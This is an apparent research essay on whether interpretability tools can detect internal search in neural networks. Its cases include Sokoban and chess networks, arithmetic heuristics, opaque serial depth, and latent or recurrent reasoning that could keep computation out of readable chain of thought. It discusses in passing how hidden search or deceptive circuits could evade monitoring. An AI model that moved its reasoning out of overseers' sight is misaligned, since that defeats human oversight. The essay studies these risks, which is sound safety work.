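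After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the rules. It also learned from relatively little data and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and treated these abilities as signs of it. They also asked what to say about a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The lookup table of chess moves raises the same difficulty, and resolving it requires examining the network's internals.

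In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design. It had 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. Six extra steps of thinking time let it solve 4.7% more levels. It also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step costs reward. When the researchers made it stand still for the same length of time, it followed the route it had taken after circling for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of cases. The circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

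The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict which way each box would later move from each square. Editing the activations to change these predictions changed what the network did, so it was acting on a stored plan. But they couldn't find two plans represented at the same time, or anything that would decide between plans, such as an estimate of how good each one was. They concluded that the evidence of a plan was conclusive, but that they had "very little evidence" of search from inside the network. They also reported that probes and sparse autoencoders were not enough to work out the algorithm.

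In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar probes on their own network of this type. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to make the network choose the long one. Edits to the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% of the time for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits.

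Bush and colleagues also watched plans form in the network. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a path ran into a problem and the network replaced it with a longer one. They said this resembled a parallel search from both ends, but their evidence that the network used this algorithm was mostly examples.

### How the Sokoban network chooses a path

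Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the network from the 2024 study and found much of its planning mechanism in the weights. The network's memory includes 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. Many of these channels store the plan directly. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value on a square means a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan in roughly four steps.

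1. **Start.** Learned filters read the board and activate these channels near the boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** Other filters lengthen each piece of path a little at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The filters for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so paths mostly turn when they can't continue.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. The filters that extend a path also spread these values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
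4. **Choose.** If two paths leave a square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is active.

The fourth step compares plans. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and saw both appear in the channels, one slightly stronger than the other. Within two moves, the stronger route had suppressed the weaker one. When they deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

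This can turn a slight advantage into a decision. For example, suppose each direction's new strength is 1.2 times its old strength minus 0.6 times its rival's, with a minimum of zero. Strengths of 1.00 and 0.90 then become 0.66 and 0.48 after one step, 0.50 and 0.18 after two, and 0.50 and 0 after three.

This network seems to meet the bare definition of internal search, because it holds candidate paths and selects among them by their strength. It is less clear what the strength measures, because strength doesn't track a path's length, although every step reduces the reward. The network usually picks shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. In conference slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*,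 the same team calls this function "sort of a value function", which seems more accurate. The search is also far from general-purpose, because the network's filters encode how things move on a Sokoban board.

The explanation covers much of the network's behaviour but not all of it. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from one moment to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, but they understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. Multiplying the extension filters by 1.4 helped the network hold longer paths in memory, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board after training only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of filter and the same competition between paths in four other networks.

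The 2024 result was therefore a false negative. The team suspected search, had full access to a tiny network and looked for the part that chooses between plans, but didn't find it until about a year later. They had checked whether probes for the network's expected reward showed separate values for different plans. There may have been no separate values to find, because the numbers that store each path also determine which path the network chooses. The third of the five conditions for finding search probably held, since the team could already use probes to read the plan from the activations. They failed to trace how the paths interact and to recognise the result as a choice.

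### Trees, graphs and shortest paths

Smaller networks trained on artificial problems are easier to explain. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) analysed a small transformer that finds paths in trees. A tree has only one route from its root to any given goal, so the network can start at the goal and step back from each node to its parent until it reaches the root, with no alternative routes to compare.

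A general graph has dead ends and may offer several routes. Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), found that small transformers can learn to compute the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes in parallel. Each layer merges sets from earlier layers, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with depth. The network can then choose a next step from which the goal is reachable. It explores many routes in parallel this way, but judges them only by whether they reach the goal.

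*MINAR* (2026) describes a graph neural network, a type of network whose connections follow the graph it receives. Researchers trained it to predict the shortest distance from a starting point to every other node, and extracted a small circuit that matches the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a textbook method. In that algorithm, each node $v$ keeps the shortest distance $d_v$ found so far and updates it from its neighbours $u$:

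$$d_v \leftarrow \min\left(d_v,\ \min_u\,(d_u+w_{uv})\right),$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the link from $u$ to $v$. If one neighbour is 3 from the start and 4 from the node, and another is 5 from the start and 1 from the node, the algorithm compares 7 with 6 and keeps 6. This is a comparison of alternatives by an explicit criterion, and it happens at every node.

These examples show that ordinary training can produce networks that range from following a single path to comparing many. They are weaker evidence of how well the tools would work on a language model. Jenner and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind used networks built for research, on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. A language model may use the same components for many different tasks.

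### Knowing what to look for

In all of these investigations, the researchers began with a good idea of what they might find. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess programs, and so "we know what reasoning to look for". Researchers who study open-ended text have much less prior knowledge to guide them.

| What investigators need | Chess | Sokoban | Open-ended text |
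|---|---|---|---|
| Places to look | 64 squares | The matching square in each layer | Any token, in any direction of the activations |
| The correct plan | Supplied with each puzzle | Visible once the network has finished the level | Partly visible in the text that follows |
| The form of one step | A move between two squares | A direction on a square | Unknown |
| Rival plans | Puzzles with two good lines | Levels with two routes | Usually unknown |

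The correct plan matters because a probe needs labelled examples. Bush and colleagues generated theirs automatically by letting the network play 3,000 levels and recording where each box went. Researchers can do the same for a language model with words it goes on to write, as the couplet studies did with rhymes. But if a model considers an argument for an essay and rejects it, the argument won't appear in the finished essay, so researchers would have no label to train the probe on.

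Jenner and colleagues thought that the chess network might store a future move on either the square the piece leaves or the square where it lands, both reasonable guesses. Almost all of the effect came from the landing squares, and they don't know why. Cruz also found negligible effects on the starting squares. Even in a chess network, then, a team that tested only the starting squares would probably have reported no sign of look-ahead.

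The procedure that Bush and colleagues recommend has the same weakness. Its first step is to list concepts a network might plan with, and they chose the direction in which the player enters each square and the direction in which a box leaves it. If the probes had failed, that would have been evidence only against planning with those two concepts, since the network might still have planned with concepts that describe the whole board.

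Taufeeque and colleagues found the path channels by examining all 96 channels in the Sokoban network by hand, which worked because the network was small and many channels had a clear meaning on their own. Nobody could examine the millions of features in a large model's transcoder by hand. Even in the Sokoban network, where researchers knew the game's rules, could see the whole board and suspected search, more than a fifth of the channels remained unlabelled.

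Success in finding search in game-playing networks therefore probably overstates the chance of recognising it in a model that is producing text. The gap would be smaller for language tasks that resemble puzzles. If a model has to find a route through a described maze without writing anything down, researchers know the possible routes and can build pairs of mazes with different best routes. A failure to find search would be easier to interpret on this task than on essay writing, but the result would apply mainly to mazes.

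### Search without a separate part for it

*clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that networks will mix heuristics and bits of optimization, with no separate module for the optimization. This raises a different difficulty, because a researcher who examined each piece of such a network would see heuristics and might conclude that it contained nothing else.

The Sokoban network supports part of this argument. It has no separate planner, and the same filters both extend and erase paths. It also has no central list of plans, because plans compete square by square. Leela also mixes look-ahead with heuristics. The logit lens shows its preferred move changing from greedy captures in early layers to more complex ideas in later ones, and a general preference for safety can outweigh a line it has calculated correctly.

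But researchers found planning in both networks by looking for its parts instead of a single module. In the Sokoban network, the path channels hold candidate paths, the filters that encode how boxes move compute the consequences, and mutual suppression between directions selects among the candidates. Researchers can test each part separately, even if the whole search isn't in one place.

Networks that don't search can have some of the same parts as networks that do. Jenner and colleagues say that the heads that follow knight or rook moves probably serve many simpler purposes too. Finding one part is therefore only weak evidence of search, but failing to find any of them, with tools that would have detected them, would be fairly good evidence against it. A network with no candidates and nothing that chooses between them has no search hidden among its heuristics, so a null result would be correct.

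Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can use a collection of heuristics instead of a general method even for arithmetic, which seems to call for an algorithm. The question for language models is how often interpretability tools could distinguish such heuristics from a general method.

### Planting a search on purpose

Researchers could directly measure how well analysts detect search by putting a known search procedure into some networks and leaving it out of others that behave the same way. Analysts would then examine all the networks without knowing which ones contained the procedure. Their answers would give their sensitivity and false alarm rate.

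Interpretability methods can be tested on transformers whose correct explanation is known in advance. Tracr, a compiler published by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained more realistic transformers to contain known circuits and used them to compare methods of finding circuits. Most of the tasks are small, such as counting or sorting tokens. No published study appears to have planted a search among plans in a language model and measured how often interpretability tools detect it.

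*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* specifies a transformer that checks what is reachable before it moves, which could be used to test whether analysts can detect search. Someone could build that mechanism into a few layers of a model that also does ordinary language tasks, then ask analysts what the model does on a wide range of prompts. A compiled mechanism might be easier to find than one produced by training, because its variables would be neater and overlap less with the model's other variables. If so, the analysts' success rate would be an upper estimate of how often they would find search that training produced.

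Training a network to imitate an algorithm would be more realistic, but the network might not learn the algorithm. *MINAR* reports that a network trained to run Bellman–Ford and another graph algorithm in parallel had learned a shortcut. Anyone running such a test would first have to confirm that the planted search was there, which requires some of the understanding the test is meant to measure.

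The test would also need a fair number of networks. If analysts found the search in all $n$ of them, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result at 95% confidence would be

$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

Five successes out of five would show only that sensitivity was above about 55%, and ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%. The analysts would have to succeed on 29 networks in a row to establish that sensitivity was above 90%.

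The published successes can't replace such a test. Researchers chose Leela and the Sokoban network because they already suspected look-ahead or planning, and teams that found nothing in other networks may not have published. The successes also come mostly from probes, activation patching and direct inspection of weights, while many of the null results on language models come from sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs, which the successful studies hardly tested. The exception is the 2024 Sokoban study, where sparse autoencoders failed to reveal the network's planning algorithm.

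## The case that the failure to find search still counts

Nobody knows how often interpretability tools would detect a search that someone had planted in a language model. People who doubt that these models contain hidden optimizers can still give reasons to take the null result seriously:

- A general-purpose optimizer would serve many tasks, so it would be large, often active and hard to miss.
- When researchers have worked out how a language model does something, they have mostly found heuristics.
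- A forward pass has room for only a limited number of steps that depend on each other.
- A model can search in its written reasoning, where people can read it, so it has less need to search internally.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Belrose and Pope wrote about what training would produce, and much of the evidence for the other claims comes from research on arithmetic or on the monitoring of written reasoning.

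### A mechanism that is always running

If a general-purpose search mechanism is as hard to build as Belrose and Pope think, training should keep it only if it improves predictions on many kinds of text, which means it would often be active. If it ran in a tenth of the behaviours that researchers study, the chance that none of fifty randomly chosen behaviours would involve it is $0.9^{50}$, or about half of one percent. Researchers should therefore have found it by now, even while studying something else.

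Researchers might not have recognised search, though. If they noticed it in only 5% of the behaviours where it ran, there would be a 78% chance that they missed it in all fifty studies. For example, they could easily label a feature for *promising option* as *positive sentiment*.

The search mechanism might also be small. The whole Sokoban network has about 0.004% as many parameters as a 32-billion-parameter language model. A general-purpose search would have to handle much more than boxes and walls, but a language model already contains much of the knowledge such a search would need. It has learned which chess moves are legal and roughly what flights cost, because this helps it predict text. Training might only have to add a part that retrieves candidates, compares them and outputs the best one.

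A sceptic can reply that this part would still connect to chess, flights and everything else, so disabling it should damage all of them at once. The prediction is useful, but such damage wouldn't necessarily indicate search, because many components serve several tasks and most of them probably do ordinary work such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether language models learn general methods, because a short algorithm works for every pair of numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as *226 − 68 =*. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

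In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to carry out most of the computation. Many had simple patterns of activity. One was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even.

A made-up example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. One rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points, so the model outputs it. This is not search, because the network never generates 158 as a candidate and then tests it.

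Nikankin and colleagues tested the explanation by disabling all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. Heuristics already explained the arithmetic of the earliest version that was good at it, so the heuristics did not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

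Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds numbers using features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Both 85 and 95 end in 5, so other features have to supply the rough size of the answer.

These results support Belrose and Pope's view. If training produces a collection of rules even where a compact algorithm exists, it seems less likely to produce a general-purpose search, which is much harder to specify. But there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on evidence from arithmetic.

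The labels are approximate. Nikankin and colleagues labelled a neuron with a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and the prompts that fit the rule met a threshold of 0.6. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, leaving nearly 300 without a recognisable pattern. Some labelled neurons also did not always match their rule. For example, a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even might stay inactive on *226 − 68*. The researchers warn that they could define only the kinds of rule that people can recognise.

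The labels also don't explain the model's mistakes very well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right. The two groups were separated by a slight difference in how strongly the neurons promoted the correct answer. Knowing which rules apply therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will succeed.

The prompts were also narrow. Every number had to fit into a single token, and the researchers kept only prompts that the models completed correctly. They say that models which split numbers into digits might work differently, since the methods taught in school work one digit at a time. Adding two numbers doesn't require choosing among plans, so finding heuristics there is weak evidence about how models solve problems that do.

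Researchers also solve easy mechanisms first. If a tenth of a model's mechanisms were searches, and researchers were a tenth as likely to work out a search as a heuristic, only about one solved mechanism in 90 would be a search. Some solved mechanisms are also not heuristics. The Sokoban network compares paths, and Nikankin and colleagues cite small networks that learned real algorithms for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A sceptic could fairly answer that those networks were trained on a single task, whereas a language model has to divide its capacity among thousands of tasks.

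### How many steps fit into a forward pass

The number of layers in a model limits how many reasoning steps can build on one another, and this limit doesn't depend on whether anybody would recognise a search. A hypothetical model with 60 layers might need the first 10 to read the prompt and the last 10 to turn a decision into a word. If each step that depends on the previous one takes two layers, the remaining 40 layers leave room for 20 such steps.

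Suppose that evaluating a plan takes four steps to follow its consequences and one more to compare it with the best plan so far. The model could then evaluate only four plans one after another. If each move took a separate step, the model could not follow even one line of 21 moves.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this idea precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, using a measure they call opaque serial depth. They break a network into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. The count restarts whenever the computation passes through something people can read, such as a written token.

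Operations that can run at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two, then one. In their example, a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The layers contribute depths of 2, 4 and 3, for a total of 9. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 on the depth.

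Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a convenient approximation for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activations of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right).$$

If the invented model has activations of 8,192 numbers and reads 131,072 tokens, its depth is $60\times(52+17+17)=5{,}160$. Each of these steps is much smaller than a step of reasoning, since multiplying an activation by a column of weights and adding up the results takes 14 of them. Doubling the model's width raises the depth by less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds about 17,000.

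Theoretical work also supports the claim that planning can need more depth than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems in which each action changes the situation for the next. They infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens or a few hidden steps.

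However, a search doesn't have to evaluate its candidates one at a time. The invented model could evaluate all of them together in four steps, which leaves 16 for comparing them. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets*, an online essay, points out that choosing the larger of two numbers is easy for a neural network. One way is

$$\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If each round of comparisons halves the number of candidates, 16 rounds are enough to choose from 65,536. The network would run out of space in its activations long before it ran out of layers.

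Some problems that look serial have parallel shortcuts. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth can't tell whether two points in an arbitrarily large graph are connected, assuming standard conjectures, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can. Making the input a thousand times longer therefore requires only a fixed number of extra layers. So limited depth is a good argument against long chains of dependent reasoning in one pass, but not against a short comparison of many candidates.

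### What models solve without writing anything down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how much of this depth models manage to use. Their task is to find the way through a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. Given the end of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre reveals the answer, so the model must trace the connections. They trained each model on branches of only one length and gave it feedback only on its final answer.

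| Model and method | Longest branch handled |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after further training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best result on branches longer than those used in further training | 8 |
| Models that wrote out their steps | 20, the longest tried |

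These scores are generous because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for one number of branches. Larger models did much better with extra branches than with longer ones. The written version also took only 20 training updates to learn.

The obstacle seems to be training rather than a shortage of layers. Xu and colleagues note that Saparov and colleagues (2025) got small transformers to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a forward pass by training them on a mixture of short and long problems. A model that has learned to solve the short problems can extend the same method to the long ones. When every problem is long, the model gets no credit for a partial method, so training rarely finds the complete one.

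For the sceptic, this is another reason to doubt that deep internal search would appear without help. But ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems, which is closer to the conditions under which Saparov's networks succeeded. GPT-5.4 learned from such a mixture and still managed only seven steps, though on an artificial puzzle that may not resemble its training. The method Xu and colleagues found in their small transformer is also not clearly a search, because its attention mostly followed the path back from the target without comparing branches.

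Models can answer many other questions with little written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models scored between 68% and 95% on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions when they could write at most 32 tokens. This doesn't strictly test a single forward pass, since each token takes its own pass. The scores also provide little evidence about search, because such questions mostly require knowledge and a few steps of inference.

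The newest models may be better at hidden reasoning. In September 2026, MBaert's *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* reported an informal test in which OpenAI's models had to carry out long sequences of simple calculations without writing any intermediate results. At a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra could handle sequences roughly four times as long as the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was using statistical shortcuts on some of the problems, so MBaert designed new problems on which the obvious shortcuts didn't work, and Astra's lead shrank to about a factor of three.

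### Networks that reuse their layers

All these depth limits assume that information can return from the last layer to the first only through readable text. Some designs remove that restriction. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of writing a token. By Sheffield and colleagues' method, a hundred such steps would raise the invented model's depth from 5,160 to 516,000. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing each token, which also lets it reuse a subroutine without relearning it in later layers.

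*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) suggests that latent reasoning can help networks learn to search. Its two latent-reasoning models learned without seeing any intermediate steps. They did better than both an ordinary model and one that reasoned in text on problems deeper than those in training. The paper's title calls what they learned a "recurrent search algorithm".

A design's opaque serial depth can depend on what people can interpret. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, improves a whole block of text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is at most 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what it passes between rounds, but up to 28.6 times if they can't.

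Outsiders can't settle the question for Astra. After reports that it had a recurrent design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Sheffield and colleagues think this would still allow a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models. MBaert raises the possibility that early passes through the layers can read what later passes stored at previous tokens, which would let the hidden chain grow with the length of the text even when each token gets only a few passes. It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether his figure covers one token or a whole response. A reader of MBaert's post replied that other statements by OpenAI indicate there is no recurrence, in which case the test results need a different explanation.

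The argument from depth is strong for standard transformers but may not hold for their successors. A failure to find search in Haiku or Gemma 3 would be weak evidence that a looped model contains none, even one that is no larger.

### Searching in text instead

Limited depth may also force a model to write out long searches. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, building on earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, argue that a standard transformer has to use its chain of thought for sufficiently long serial reasoning. Nanda similarly thinks that a model probably needs to write out intermediate steps for tasks at the limit of its ability. The star-graph results fit this view, since models learned the written method almost immediately but could not learn the hidden one at the same length.

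On this account, researchers have been looking for search inside the network while it was happening in the model's visible output. The null result would then be correct for a single forward pass, but it wouldn't rule out search by the model as a whole.

A model's written reasoning could contribute less to its answer than it appears to. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* cites experiments in which researchers removed or replaced part of this reasoning without hurting the final answer. A model might choose a plan internally and then write an argument for it. The model's limited depth wouldn't prevent this on a problem that needs only a short comparison.

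Models can also learn to do internally what they first learned to do in text. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed them. It ended up solving two-branch graphs with branches of length six without writing out any steps, twice the length it had learned to solve without this training. The technique did not scale fully to more complicated graphs. Still, it shows that written search can help a model learn hidden search, and a developer who trained models to give shorter answers might cause this by accident.

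Even when a model searches by writing text, it needs some machinery in each forward pass to propose the next candidate, judge it and decide when to stop. If each of these jobs is done in one pass, a researcher looking at a single token would see only a rule for what to write next. A general-purpose search could therefore be spread over hundreds of tokens without the computation behind any one of them looking like an optimizer. Readers could follow the search as long as the text stayed legible and the model relied on it, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that training can garble written reasoning without changing the depth of the network.

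### Running only the understood part

All of these arguments leave some of the model unexplained. One reader of Nanda's 2025 post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, which would exclude any deceptive circuit in the rest. Ideally, the stripped-down model would still be good enough to automate research or supervise other systems.

Applied to search, the proposal replaces a difficult claim with a testable one. Researchers would only have to show that the model works as well without the remaining 0.1%, not that the 0.1% contains no optimizer. If the model did work as well, that part could be left out, and any search in it could do no harm because it would never run.

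The arithmetic study is a small version of this. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages, and the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance by their measure. But they tested it only on arithmetic, and only on prompts the model already answered correctly. Nobody is close to doing the same for a whole language model. Another reader, replying to the proposal, wrote that existing explanations account for something like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. The replacement models used in circuit tracing also often predict a different next token from the original model.

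Nanda's deeper objection was that researchers may not understand the part they keep, the sparse dictionary's reconstruction. Its exact activation values could carry a lot of unexplained information, and its features may not mean quite what their labels suggest.

Suppose an *accountant* feature is active at a strength of 1.03. The label might explain why the feature is active, but not why its strength is 1.03 instead of 0.97. If later layers can distinguish 100 levels of strength, one feature can carry between six and seven bits of information beyond its label. Fifty active features could carry about 330 bits, more than enough to store how good several plans are. If the model used the strengths this way, the stripped-down model would perform well because it still contained the search.

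A stricter test would replace each strength with the value a person would predict from the label and the prompt. If the model still worked, it didn't need anything in the exact values that the person couldn't predict. Nanda accepts that a stricter definition of understanding might answer his objection. He would still worry about a long tail of heuristics, because he doesn't know what could emerge from combining many pieces that each make sense. The Sokoban network gives some reason for that worry, since its filters only extend or erase bits of path, but together they choose between plans. However, he mainly doubts whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

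Good performance would also be evidence only about the tasks tested, and losing a search the model rarely runs would barely change the average score. Good performance is enough for someone who wants a safer model to use, but it wouldn't show that the original model had no search.

### Two different conclusions

The sceptical argument works much better against one large, always-active search module than against search in general. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that someone gives a 5% chance to such a module, 25% to search that is only small, rare or spread out, and 70% to no search. Suppose also that existing research had a 90% chance of finding the module if it existed, but only a 5% chance of finding the other kinds of search.

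| Possibility | Before the null result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Large, always-active search module | 5% | 0.5% |
| Only small, rare or spread-out search | 25% | 25.2% |
| No search | 70% | 74.3% |

The null result makes the module ten times less likely. It makes less conspicuous kinds of search very slightly more likely, because the failure to find anything is weaker evidence against them than against the module. This evidence therefore barely supports moving from "the model contains no big optimizer" to "the model contains no search."

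The argument from heuristics makes the module even less likely, and it is probably weak evidence against the smaller kinds too. Limited depth is evidence against long searches of any size in standard transformers. But neither argument gives much reason to doubt that a network sometimes holds a few candidates in parallel and picks the best. The experiment in which Haiku's choice among three answers followed its *correct answer* feature comes close to showing that this happens.
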